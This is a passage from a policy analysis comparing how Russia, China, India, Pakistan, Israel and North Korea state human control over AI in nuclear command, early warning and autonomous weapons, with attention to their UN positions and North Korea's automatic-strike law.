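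Russia's two texts also differ on the value of human judgement. In the submission, Russia lists an operator's "moral, religious, ethical attitudes", along with mistakes and physical condition, among the factors that can worsen the effects of weapons, and it expects AI to reduce the problem. Vorontsov repeated the point to the UN Disarmament Commission in April 2026 and described human control as a way to secure compliance with the law. By that reasoning, a weapon that complies better than its operator would need less human control. That may be true of a missile interceptor. But in a nuclear crisis, an officer's moral reluctance to report a doubtful attack as certain could prevent a war, and the national report seems to reflect this when it calls judgement decisive. Russia has not explained when each view applies.

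### Early warning, the rocket forces and conventional targeting

Official Russian statements give little detail on how the armed forces use AI. According to the submission, Russia adopted a "Concept of Activities" for developing and using AI weapons in 2022, but the submission does not describe its contents. The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Moscow nuclear ready for AI era* (2024) reports that Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister responsible for arms control, was confident that Russia's recent work on nuclear deterrence would protect it for decades, even amid competition in AI. In the report, he does not describe any use of AI in the nuclear arsenal. Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026), the Russian parliament's newspaper, reported an October 2026 warning by the president's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, that some countries were using AI for military purposes and that Russia must be ready.

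Saltini's study shows that this reticence is unusual. She collected references to possible uses of AI in nuclear command by the five nuclear-weapon states, from early warning to secure communications. All her entries for Russia come from experts, whereas she found official sources on at least some of these uses for each of the other four states. Her table dates from 2023 and is not exhaustive, but later official statements have not supplied the missing information.

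Those experts expect AI in warning systems to detect threats quickly and predict damage. They say AI already helps guard fixed and mobile sites and patrol routes, and supports day-to-day combat management. Some also see a use for it in planning retaliation and perhaps in sending launch orders semi-automatically, which recalls Perimeter, the Soviet-built system for passing on launch orders if an attack destroys the leadership. Dmitry Stefanovich, a Moscow security researcher, wrote in an article for the Russian International Affairs Council that AI technologies "are used or planned for use" to improve the missile attack warning system and make nuclear control circuits more resilient. His wording leaves open whether any of this has entered service.

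Evidence on the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based long-range missiles, mostly concerns tasks far more routine than proposing a launch. The survey *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* describes a model that weighs signs of the equipment's technical condition, which helps to find faulty launchers. The survey also quotes Vasily Burenok, the head of a military research institute, who considers AI one of the main directions of scientific and technological progress. His institute's position gives his view some weight in military circles, but it is still an opinion about where technology is going.

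Russian engineers publish more freely on conventional targeting and air defence. Khomyakov, Logvinov and colleagues (2025), from a design bureau in Tula, propose a concept for using AI to combine regional radars into a single picture of the airspace. Their paper does not show that the missile warning network uses AI. Saltini's sources also want radar to recognise targets better, including for long-range conventional weapons and new nuclear ones. If both used the same recognition software, a Russian promise about nuclear weapons would depend on the quality of software made for conventional ones.

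Commentators disagree about how much the human will matter. Vadim Kozyulin of the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru (2026) that Russia consistently stresses the human role and the responsibility of individuals and the state. Alexander Sidyakin, who chairs the lower house's committee on digital development, expects human involvement in the next war to be minimal, according to UA.News' *The Russian State Duma called for preparations for war using AI* (2026). UA.News is a Ukrainian outlet and Sidyakin does not make military policy, so his forecast does not show that the official line is insincere. In the Gaidar Institute's *Andrey Zubarev*, the economist argues that AI already determines which options reach a commander, and that decision systems pose a greater risk than autonomous drones. If he is right, the official whom Russia holds responsible may be choosing only from options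 that software has selected.

### Can undefined terms be useful?

Russia argues that "meaningful human control" should be kept out of agreements because the term has no agreed meaning. But "decisive human involvement and judgment" has no agreed meaning either. Russia has not said how long the judgement should take, what the person must see or which decisions the judgement must determine.

Russia could answer that the two phrases serve different purposes. Its national report describes its own practice and does not propose a standard for judging other countries. A vague term in a treaty can be used against a rival, while a vague term in a national report mainly leaves readers uncertain. This is a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy, but it also means that the formula offers rivals little reassurance, since they cannot tell whether Russia has departed from it.

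Undefined terms can still be useful in law. Proportionality has no numerical threshold, yet Russia relies on it throughout its case for existing law. Governments, armies and courts have given the term meaning by arguing over particular strikes. "Meaningful human control" could acquire meaning in the same way if states discussed cases under it, but Russia considers it inappropriate to bring the term into the discussion. Russia also says that states must agree on a "basic language" before they talk about restrictions. By holding both positions, it can postpone restrictions for as long as it likes, whether or not it intends to. Kommersant reports that Moscow has repeatedly indicated that international limits on military AI will be necessary one day.

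The June 2026 paper leaves some room for progress. Russia is willing to discuss definitions, confidence-building measures and "AI systems that directly support combat operations", which could include software that recommends targets. But it insists that any exchange of information be voluntary, and it doubts the value of openness in itself. The European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) quotes the national report's statement that the "mechanical enhancement of transparency" does not necessarily reduce strategic risks. *Messages from Moscow* adds that Russia will not pursue risk reduction through the group of five nuclear-weapon states for now.

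Russia has already published eight means of control, which are more concrete than "appropriate levels of human judgment". It could be more precise by saying which of them it applies to missile warning. This would be a national statement in Russia's own terms, so its objection to foreign criteria would not apply.

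## China: human control alongside no first use

China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and it asks other governments to judge its nuclear forces by that promise, which has nothing to do with AI. The government repeats in its white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) that the promise holds "at any time and under any circumstances". It also promises that people will keep control of weapons that use AI. But the paper covers nuclear forces and military AI in separate chapters, and it never discusses the use of AI in nuclear command.

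### Why Beijing puts the largest arsenals first

China argues that nuclear danger comes mainly from governments that keep very large arsenals and reserve the right to strike first. Its State Council Information Office therefore says that the United States and Russia, which have the most warheads, should first make "drastic and substantive reductions" that others can verify, and that the other nuclear-weapon states should join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe". China also wants all five nuclear-weapon states to promise one another not to strike first. It sent the other four a draft treaty to that effect in January 1994 and raised the idea again in July 2024.

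China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, assigns blame more directly. In *中国裁军事务大使沈健在 2026 年裁军谈判会议* (Shen, 2026), he told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that certain countries cling to huge arsenals in pursuit of absolute superiority, which he said makes it very hard to advance any proposal for nuclear arms control.

The government reasons similarly about openness. It believes that transparency about intentions and policies matters most at present, and it calls its no-first-use policy "the most practical measure of transparency". It does not disclose how many warheads it has. In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, Rust (2025) notes that China had not published a white paper on arms control since 2005 and that the new one may disappoint readers who hoped to learn more about China's arsenal and strategic thinking.

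In the white paper, China argues that no single measure for reducing nuclear risk can suit all the nuclear-weapon states, because their forces, policies and surroundings differ so much. That argument would also apply to a common rule on AI in nuclear command.

This argument is partly right, because a country with a smaller arsenal depends more on hiding it, so the same disclosure can do it more harm. But a rule that a person must check a warning of attack would not reveal where any missile is. A country with a small arsenal can also start a nuclear war by mistake, so which countries should disarm first has little to do with who should check the software.

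Checking matters more as China's forces change. China says it keeps its arsenal at the minimum its security requires, but also that it is improving "strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response". AI could be useful for all four, but the government does not say whether it uses AI for any of them.

### What human control means in the Chinese texts

The white paper's section on military AI is China's fullest recent statement on the subject. In it, the government says that people must bear "ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". It also insists that human beings rather than weapons should decide the outcome of a war.

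The idea of "human primacy" is much older than AI. Mao Zedong argued in 1938 that people, not things, are decisive in war, and Chinese officers have learned this ever since. Human primacy is therefore partly a belief about how wars are won, and an army could sincerely hold it while letting software choose most of its targets.

The words about unauthorised actions suggest that China thinks of control largely as obedience to the leadership's orders. In its chapter on nuclear weapons, China's State Council Information Office describes a highly centralised command in which units act in the "strictest and most accurate compliance" with the orders of the Central Military Commission, the body headed by Xi Jinping that commands the armed forces. It adds that strict regulations and reliable technical means prevent any accidental or unauthorised launch. On this reading, control rules out a machine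 that fires by itself, but not one whose advice leads the leadership to order a launch.

China made a similar case to the UN Secretary-General in April 2025, under the same resolution that prompted Russia's list of eight means of control. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), submitted by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, asks states always to treat the human as "the final subject of responsibility". The ministry says that major countries in particular should not seek absolute military advantage through AI. It also proposes that each state, under its own laws, test and assess systems according to their level of risk and manage the riskier ones more strictly. This could be useful for nuclear warning software, which would presumably belong in the highest category, but the submission does not describe the categories or mention nuclear weapons.

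China has repeated the commitment several times in 2026. In March a reporter asked the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. He replied that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control to avoid a "technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026).

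Shen Jian spoke on 15 June at the first UN meeting devoted to military AI. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), a short summary of his speech, reports that he called military AI an irreversible trend, said that relevant weapon systems should stay under human control "at all times", and asked for consensus-based rules that include every state. "At all times" is stronger than the white paper's wording, since it seems to exclude a weapon that people control only until they launch it. The summary does not mention nuclear command, but Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that many participants insisted that humans must make decisions on nuclear use. It also reports that the United States did not attend.

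China makes nearly all of this conditional on safety rules not being used to deny technology to other countries. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs wants states to reduce risks "while not hindering innovation and peaceful uses of technologies". Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*, made a related complaint to the General Assembly's disarmament committee that an unnamed country was exploiting cybersecurity to suppress others. The white paper opposes the abuse of export controls and criticises a "small yard with high fences", the phrase American officials have used for strict controls on a limited set of technologies.

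The United States has given grounds for this worry by restricting sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, partly because the same chips can train a medical model or a system for recognising military targets. If an agreement on military AI tried to limit what countries can build, its members might well enforce it through similar restrictions. The worry is a much weaker objection to rules for nuclear command than to rules for AI in general, because a promise that an officer will examine a missile warning requires no limit on chips.

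### Five criteria for an unacceptable weapon

China has been more specific about autonomous weapons. Its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), divides them into unacceptable weapons, which states should prohibit, and acceptable weapons, which states should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics.

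| Characteristic | China's description | An example that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough lethal payload, and the means to use it | A drone that finds targets for other weapons |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | A weapon whose operator approves one step of the attack |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to stop the operation once it has started | A weapon with an abort command |
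| Indiscriminate killing | Kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | A weapon programmed to attack only tanks |
| Evolution | Learns from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond human expectations | A weapon whose software stays fixed after testing |

China proposes a legal ban, modelled on the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers, on weapons that have all five characteristics. The radar-hunting munition that the United States, Britain and France could all use is lethal and may be autonomous for its whole flight. But it attacks only certain radars and does not learn, so it falls well short of the ban's threshold.

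The proposed ban would also fail to cover a much worse weapon. Suppose an army releases a drone over a town and cannot recall it, and the drone attacks every person it detects. The drone has four of the five characteristics, but it falls outside the ban because its software does not learn. Existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and China says all weapons must comply with that law, so using the drone this way would still be illegal, but the ban would add nothing. It would cover only weapons that hardly any commander would want, because they would be impossible to stop and might develop beyond their intended purpose. China's wording, "include but not limited to", leaves room for more characteristics, but adding a sixth to a cumulative list would make the ban even narrower.

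*Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a Cambridge researcher's analysis published by the Lieber Institute, calls the threshold "remarkably narrow" and finds that China kept it unchanged through the 2025 meetings. It describes China's approach as closest to a human *on* the loop, with plenty of room for autonomy. It also attributes a policy of "meaningful human control" to China, but the Chinese papers of 2022 and 2025 use only the term "human control". That is a weaker commitment because it includes no test of whether the person has enough time or information.

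The second category, acceptable weapons, is stricter than this criticism suggests. An acceptable weapon must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend it "at any time". If China means this literally, many weapons do not qualify. No one can suspend an ordinary homing missile after launch, or a loitering munition once jamming cuts its radio link. Such weapons fall into neither category, because they lack some of the five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon but nobody can stop them. China does not say what states should do with them. It leaves each country to choose its own measures for the acceptable category, so each government would probably settle the question in its own favour.

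The paper's treatment of reconnaissance is more relevant to nuclear weapons. China argues that autonomy outside the "killing chain" causes no humanitarian concern, citing drones that collect intelligence as an example. Two paragraphs later, it describes the killing chain as observation, orientation, decision and action. Reconnaissance drones carry out observation, so the example contradicts the definition.

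Much like the drone, a missile-warning system observes and helps leaders to orient themselves. It carries no lethal payload, so China's first criterion excludes it. China's only detailed criteria for military AI therefore do not apply to strategic assessment. This exclusion does not show that China considers autonomous missile warning harmless, since the paper concerns conventional weapons and the harm they do to people on the battlefield.

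### Why China stays out of several joint texts

China joined a general call for responsible military AI at the 2023 summit in The Hague. It did not endorse the American Political Declaration or the 2024 *Blueprint for Action*, and it abstained on Resolution 80/23. In February 2026 it declined to join the declaration of the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that the Chinese delegation attended that summit and explained its concept of "human-centered" military AI.

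China's stated reasons mostly concern who writes the rules. Its State Council Information Office says that standards made by "certain country blocs" cannot replace norms that all states accept, and that nobody should use them as an excuse for sanctions. It wants the UN to play the central role and developing countries to have more of a voice. For autonomous weapons, China (2025) prefers the CCW, where decisions require consensus, and asks states to balance humanitarian concerns against "legitimate military security needs". These reasons apply well to the summits, because the hosts chose the format and a group of willing governments endorsed the results.

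They don't fit Resolution 80/23 well, because it came from the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. China's general views on nuclear weapons offer a better explanation. It believes that transparency should be voluntary, that the states with the largest arsenals should act first and that no risk-reduction measure suits every state. The resolution, however, asked states to publish policies. This explanation is an inference from the white paper, which does not discuss the vote.

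The Lieber Institute article argues that China also wants to protect its freedom to develop military AI while using the language of humanitarian law. On a binding treaty for autonomous weapons, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in October 2025 that it would support negotiations "when the conditions are mature". By this it means that states must first agree on definitions and scope. Since China can withhold its agreement, it can also decide when the conditions are mature. A month later, 156 states backed a resolution calling for faster work on such a treaty. China abstained, while the United States and Russia voted against it.

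This motive is plausible, but the record does not prove it. A government that sincerely disliked vague treaties would behave the same way. China has also been less obstructive than the other two. It was not among the five states that voted against a further resolution in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The following month, the members of the CCW agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weak result. China could have blocked the agreement, as any member could, but it did not.

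China's reluctance on nuclear weapons seems to concern the format of a commitment more than the principle of human control. In 2024, experts told GZERO Media that Beijing had avoided direct official statements on AI and nuclear launch. Later that year, Xi Jinping affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in an understanding with Joe Biden. The understanding was a short sentence agreed between equals. It did not list critical actions or require China to publish anything. China may have found these terms easier to accept than the Western formula, though neither government has said so.

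### "Intelligentised warfare" in Chinese military writing

Chinese strategists often divide modern war into stages. Machines gave the advantage in the first stage and information networks in the second. In the third, *intelligentised warfare*, the advantage goes to the side whose AI helps it understand the battlefield and decide faster.

The idea has official backing. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". The English text of the 2025 white paper says that China "advances its military intelligence". This is probably a clumsy translation of "intelligentisation", because the sentence is about modernising the armed forces, not spying. The same paper says that China will not join an AI arms race. These papers are good evidence of the direction of policy, but they do not show which decisions the armed forces would give to software.

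Military authors have been more explicit. Elsa Kania surveyed their work in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington. Some expected combat to become too fast for people to approve each action, so they would have to supervise machines instead. Chinese strategists took the program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over a champion of the board game Go as a sign that software could help commanders plan and make decisions. Others wanted AI to combine reconnaissance data into one picture or to recognise targets.

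The forecast about speed is hard to reconcile with China's diplomatic statements, because a person supervising a battle too fast to follow cannot really suspend a weapon "at any time". But the debate was about the future of mainly conventional war, and an officer who wants faster software for an air battle has not recommended it for a nuclear crisis. Articles in military journals show what officers may argue, and they should count for less than orders or doctrine.

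Later articles are also more cautious. Sam Bresnick read dozens of them for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and found defence experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust. At least until engineers solve these problems, such doubts may restrain the armed forces more than a diplomatic promise does.

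### Evidence of AI in nuclear-related systems

Public evidence shows that China's armed forces buy AI and that Chinese engineers study its use in strategic weapons, but not that AI is part of the process by which leaders would decide on nuclear use.

Official sources are the most important evidence here, but they contain few details. The official Chinese material in Saltini's 2023 survey concerns possible uses of AI in nuclear command rather than working systems.

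Drawing on technical journals, Lora Saalman, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, showed in 2018 that Chinese engineers were studying neural networks to control hypersonic glide vehicles. These vehicles manoeuvre towards their targets at more than five times the speed of sound, and some could carry nuclear warheads. The software would steer a weapon after launch and would have no part in the decision to launch it. The papers do not show that the armed forces adopted the method.

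Procurement records are better evidence of what the armed forces want to buy. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), another study for the Georgetown centre, examined 343 AI-related contracts that military units and state-owned defence companies made public in 2020. The purchases included autonomous vehicles and software for reconnaissance, target recognition and command. The sample excludes secret contracts, which presumably cover the most sensitive nuclear work, and the contracts do not show whether the products worked.

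Even a detailed contract could be hard to interpret, because the Rocket Force operates both conventional and nuclear missiles. The Pentagon believes its DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead. If a Rocket Force brigade bought software to find ships for conventional strikes, officers planning nuclear strikes might later use its output.

Foreign estimates contain the strongest claims about China's use of AI, and these are the hardest to check. The European Leadership Network judges that all five nuclear-weapon states, including China, are considering AI for their nuclear operations, but a state may consider a technology and then reject it. On this evidence, AI probably already sorts some of the surveillance data that Chinese nuclear commanders could see. It is unknown whether AI also interprets an attack or recommends a nuclear response.

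China has not published a list of the functions it counts as nuclear command and control, and the narrow usage that Su and colleagues report is an outside interpretation. The five nuclear-weapon states could record their definitions in their existing glossary of nuclear terms. China's State Council Information Office says that China led the work on two editions of it. An entry on whether early warning belongs to nuclear command would disclose very little about their forces.

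It is also unclear whether China's promise of human control covers assessment. China applies the promise to "relevant weapons systems", and a radar or a program that estimates an enemy's intentions is not obviously a weapon. The understanding with Biden does not cover assessment. No first use makes the question more important, because before retaliating Chinese leaders would have to establish that a nuclear attack had taken place or, depending on how China intends to use its early-warning system, that one was on its way. If units obey the Central Military Commission as strictly as the government describes, they would not question its order, so any doubt about the software's conclusion would have to come from the people who brief the Commission. China has not said who these people are or whether they would see the sensor data themselves.

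## India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea: what little has been stated

Russia, France and the United States made their 2026 statements on human control in national reports to the NPT review conference. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea submit no such reports, so their statements on nuclear command appear in UN speeches, explanations of votes and their own laws. Because they have so few occasions to make these statements, the absence of one is weak evidence of a country's intentions. The Arms Control Association's July 2026 survey of human-control pledges lists statements by India and Pakistan, but none by Israel or North Korea.

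### India: humans take the decision to use

On 24 February 2026 India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, spoke at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. In the official text, India (2026) acknowledges that AI in nuclear command and control "raises questions" and adds that "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". Ray (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray in the Thematic Debate on Nuclear Weapons*, had made the second point to the General Assembly's disarmament committee four months earlier.

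The Arms Control Association quotes Misri differently, as saying that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Those words are not in the official text and resemble the paraphrase in a news agency report, IANS's *India warns of rising global risks as arms control frameworks weaken* (2026). They are also broader, because decisions "regarding" nuclear weapons could include putting missiles on alert or choosing targets, while the official sentence covers only authorisation. Misri may have departed from his script, but India used the narrower wording in October, November and February, so it is the safer guide to Indian policy.

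India (2025) abstained on Resolution 80/23, saying that states do not yet share an understanding of the concepts involved and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. It added that AI "could potentially have positive effects in enhancing NC3". India therefore reserves the final decision for people but leaves open the use of AI in the warning and assessment that come before it. That assessment matters as much for India as for China, because both have pledged no first use.

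Since 1998, India has sponsored a General Assembly resolution that asks states to take nuclear weapons off hair-trigger alert and stop aiming them at targets. India has not connected this proposal with AI, but it would strengthen promises of human judgement, which mean much less when missiles can launch within minutes. If missiles take hours to prepare, an officer who doubts a software warning has time to look for other evidence.

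There is little sign that India has used the freedom it has kept. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), written by Indian analysts, reports few indications that India will automate nuclear command in the short to medium term, because political leaders control the weapons closely and Indian defence AI is at an early stage. Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026) found that a 2022 Indian defence ministry report on military AI does not contain the word "nuclear". It also found indications that manufacturers use AI to produce nuclear-capable missiles such as the Agni, but this use plays no part in launch decisions.

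Saalman also describes a "concerted refusal" by Indian envoys to discuss AI and nuclear weapons together. But her interviews date from 2018, and the statements by Ray and Misri show that India has since become willing to address the subject, at least briefly.

### India's terms for autonomous weapons

India has said more about conventional weapons. In a May 2025 working paper for the CCW, which Saalman quotes, it called human judgement and oversight "essential" in the use of autonomous weapons. It defined full autonomy as having the human out of the loop in the "cumulative execution" of identifying, selecting and engaging a target.

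The word "cumulative" appears to mean that a weapon is fully autonomous only if it performs all three functions without a person. Suppose software scans a road and marks forty vehicles as military trucks. An operator picks one, and the weapon attacks it without further instructions. Under India's definition this weapon is not fully autonomous, because a person made the selection. But the operator relied on the software to identify the vehicle as a military truck, and choosing one of the forty would not have corrected a misidentification.

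India also wants any framework to exclude uncrewed vehicles and weapons already in use with a human in or on the loop. These exclusions would exempt much of what India is buying. Saalman reports that India's official releases on military AI mostly concern uncrewed systems for border defence, counter-terrorism and conventional combat.

At the Geneva meeting on military AI in June 2026, India's ambassador Charanjeet Singh said that accountability for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", according to NDTV. He asked states to preserve human judgement throughout an AI system's life. He also promoted an Indian framework for evaluating defence AI, based on reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. India and Russia both stress human responsibility, but they would struggle to agree on how to test a system because Russia wants to keep terms such as reliability out of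 international agreements.

India has nevertheless not joined the declarations on responsible military AI from the 2023 summit in The Hague and the 2024 summit in South Korea. Singh's speech suggests why. He warned that agreements among smaller groups of states carry a "real risk of fragmentation", and said they should support the established UN forums instead of replacing them. He also asked that new rules give developing countries equitable access to AI.

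India has still supported other work on military AI. It co-sponsored the June meeting, which the UN disarmament office convened with the Netherlands and South Korea, the hosts of those two summits. India (2025) also voted for the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on military AI, but abstained on two paragraphs because it does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict. India (2025) voted for that year's resolution on autonomous weapons too, while insisting that the CCW was the right place to discuss them. India accepts the principle of human judgement each time, so it seems to object mainly to who drafts the rules and how far they might bind it.

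### Pakistan: support for a stronger phrase

Pakistan gave its view in its submission under Resolution 79/239, which also prompted the Russian and Chinese papers. According to the Arms Control Association, Pakistan noted that some states had committed to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions". It called this a principle that it "supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse".

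Pakistan has credited other governments with promising "meaningful" human control, which is a stronger promise than they made. The three Western governments promised "human control and involvement", and Biden and Xi affirmed "human control", but none of them called the control meaningful, and Russia rejects that word.

Pakistan's sentence is weaker in other respects. It supports a principle without describing Pakistan's own procedures, and it covers only decisions to employ nuclear weapons. It is also unclear whether "nuclear-weapon states" includes India and Pakistan, since the NPT's definition excludes both. Pakistan probably meant the term more broadly, because a principle that did not apply to its main rival would be of little use to it.

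Pakistan endorsed the *Blueprint for Action*, whose nuclear clause covers actions critical to "informing" a decision. It is therefore the only one of these four states to have backed a text that extends to strategic assessment. Like the Western formula, however, the *Blueprint* does not define the critical actions.

Pakistan nonetheless abstained on Resolution 80/23, and RSIS reports two objections. The first was that the resolution did not cover the full range of nuclear risks from AI outside NC3. The second, which protects secrecy, was that it overlooked differences in how states manage their command systems and what they disclose about them.

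The first may well concern India's conventional forces, though this is an inference from the military situation. ORF's analysts write that India is developing "strategic non-nuclear capabilities" to deter and respond to threats, and they count the four-day crisis with Pakistan in 2025 among the events that have strained nuclear deterrence. Saalman's survey of Indian projects includes surveillance drones, an uncrewed combat aircraft and software that evaluates threat patterns. She points out that even India's border protection has a nuclear dimension, because the country borders two nuclear-armed states.

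In a 2018 report that Saalman summarises, two Chinese researchers at Tsinghua University argued that American AI-enabled reconnaissance might threaten a nuclear force by tracking its mobile missile launchers. Such reconnaissance would be dangerous even if it missed some launchers, because the weaker side comes under pressure to strike first once it doubts that it could still retaliate.

Pakistan could make the same argument about India. During a crisis, Indian software might combine drone and satellite images and locate half of Pakistan's mobile launchers. Indian officers would check each location and could then destroy the launchers with conventional missiles. India would have kept its word not to let a machine decide on nuclear use. But Pakistani commanders who learned of the search might disperse their remaining weapons or consider using them before they lost them. A rule about AI in nuclear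 command would not address this problem, which is roughly what Pakistan said about the resolution.

If India's defence AI is as undeveloped as ORF's analysts believe, the danger lies mostly in the future. Pakistan's objection can still be reasonable, because states negotiate rules for weapons they expect to face. But the objection is a better argument for adding rules on reconnaissance and conventional strikes than for leaving nuclear command without any.

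### Israel: a promise that would reveal the weapons

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. It would have to admit that they exist to promise that people will decide on their use, or to explain who would check a warning before a nuclear response. Israel voted against Resolution 80/23, which asked for published national policies on nuclear command. Publishing such a policy would have raised the same difficulty, but the vote does not prove that this was the reason.

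The policy still leaves Israel some room to make a commitment. It could endorse a principle for all nuclear-armed states, much as Pakistan did, without saying whether it is one of them. Or it could promise that a person will approve every launch of a long-range missile, whatever the warhead. Other governments would find either commitment hard to verify, because they could not ask Israel about a nuclear command system it does not acknowledge.

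Israel has at least joined a shared position on military AI in general, as one of the CCW members that agreed by consensus in 2019 on eleven guiding principles for autonomous weapons. One principle requires humans to retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since accountability cannot pass to machines. India and Pakistan also accepted it, and Singh said something similar in Geneva. The principle is fairly undemanding, because an army could satisfy it by naming a commander who answers for whatever the software strikes, even if that commander never looked at the targets. Israel's use of targeting software in conventional war does not show how it would plan or authorise a nuclear strike.

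### North Korea: an automatic strike in law

North Korea has put more about nuclear use into law than India, Pakistan or Israel, and the wording suggests less human control. A law adopted in September 2022 requires its nuclear forces to obey the "monolithic command" of the president of State Affairs, Kim Jong Un, as TASS reported from the official English text. The law also provides for the possibility that he is unable to command.

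The clause applies when the nuclear command system is "placed in danger owing to an attack by hostile forces", according to the state news agency, as quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*. Then "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" to destroy the hostile forces. We Are The Mighty, an American military website, also quotes a phrase describing the targets as "including the starting point of provocation and the command". The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* notes that the strike is to follow an "operation plan decided in advance".

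An attack that endangered the command system could trigger this automatic strike even if Kim was unharmed, although news reports often describe the trigger as an enemy killing him. A separate clause, quoted by the Taipei Times (2022), lists nuclear and non-nuclear attacks on the leadership and the nuclear command organisation among the situations in which North Korea *can* use nuclear weapons. That wording leaves a choice that the word "shall" in the automatic clause removes.

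The law does not mention AI, and "automatically" need not refer to a machine. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Reuters that the wording may mean a senior official would be designated to authorise a strike if Kim were killed. It could also mean that missile units have orders to fire if they lose contact with the capital. The wording would also fit a technical system that launches missiles by itself, or one that sends the launch order, as the Soviet-built Perimeter was designed to do. However, the law is not evidence that North Korea has built such a system.

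Even on Panda's reading, the clause weakens human control. The designated official would be a human in the loop, but the law would already prescribe the response, leaving only the strategic assessment of whether an attack had put the command system in danger. The published wording does not indicate who makes that assessment or on what evidence. A power failure, a jammed radio link or a computer intrusion could look like the start of an attack. If a monitoring program misread one of them and the official obeyed the law, software without launch authority would in effect have caused a nuclear strike.

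North Korea revised its constitution in March 2026, and some reports claimed that the new text included the automatic strike. International Business Times UK's *Launch to Whom?* quoted the provision from a "revised Article 3". But in the Pyongyang Examiner's translation, *Constitution of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (2026)*, Article 3 concerns citizenship. The quoted words match the 2022 law almost exactly, so the report probably mistook that law for the constitution.

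The constitution did change nuclear command in other ways. *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) reports that the full text, which the government put online in November, confirms earlier accounts of Kim's stronger authority. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) adds that this includes his powers over the nuclear forces. *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026) describes a new model for delegating nuclear command, possibly meant to reduce the threat of a strike on the leadership. Delegation makes Panda's reading more likely, since Kim would have to delegate to a person.

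North Korea's exercises also suggest that people carry the orders. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, reports simulated nuclear strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts, and thinks they show skill in authenticating orders. He describes no role for AI in the exercises.

In the table, "partly stated" means that a state has made only a general or incomplete statement, or one limited to conventional weapons. "Not found" does not mean that a state rejects human control.

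| State | Authorisation | Strategic assessment | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Stated: humans would decide on nuclear use | Partly stated: general call for human judgement in military AI | Partly stated: human judgement over autonomous weapons |
| Pakistan | Stated: supports meaningful human control as a principle | Partly stated: endorsed the *Blueprint*'s wording on "informing" decisions | Partly stated: human responsibility under the CCW principles |
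| Israel | Not found | Not found | Partly stated: human responsibility under the CCW principles |
| North Korea | Partly stated: Kim commands, but the law also orders an automatic strike | Not found | Partly stated: an advance plan against the attackers and their command |

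## States without nuclear weapons: the demand for common, published rules

The General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025, with none of the nine nuclear-armed states voting in favour. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command. The governments behind it, which have no nuclear weapons, want one rule for all the states that do, and want those states to publish how they apply it.

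### Why outsiders want a say

Mexico presented the draft to the Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, on 30 October 2025. fundsforNGOs' *Understanding the UN’s Groundbreaking Resolution on AI in Nuclear Command Systems* (2025) lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as leading the effort with Mexico. All six have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (the ban treaty). The Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons in Kazakhstan, and Britain and the United States tested them on islands that now belong to Kiribati, so both countries have lived with the effects of nuclear decisions made elsewhere.

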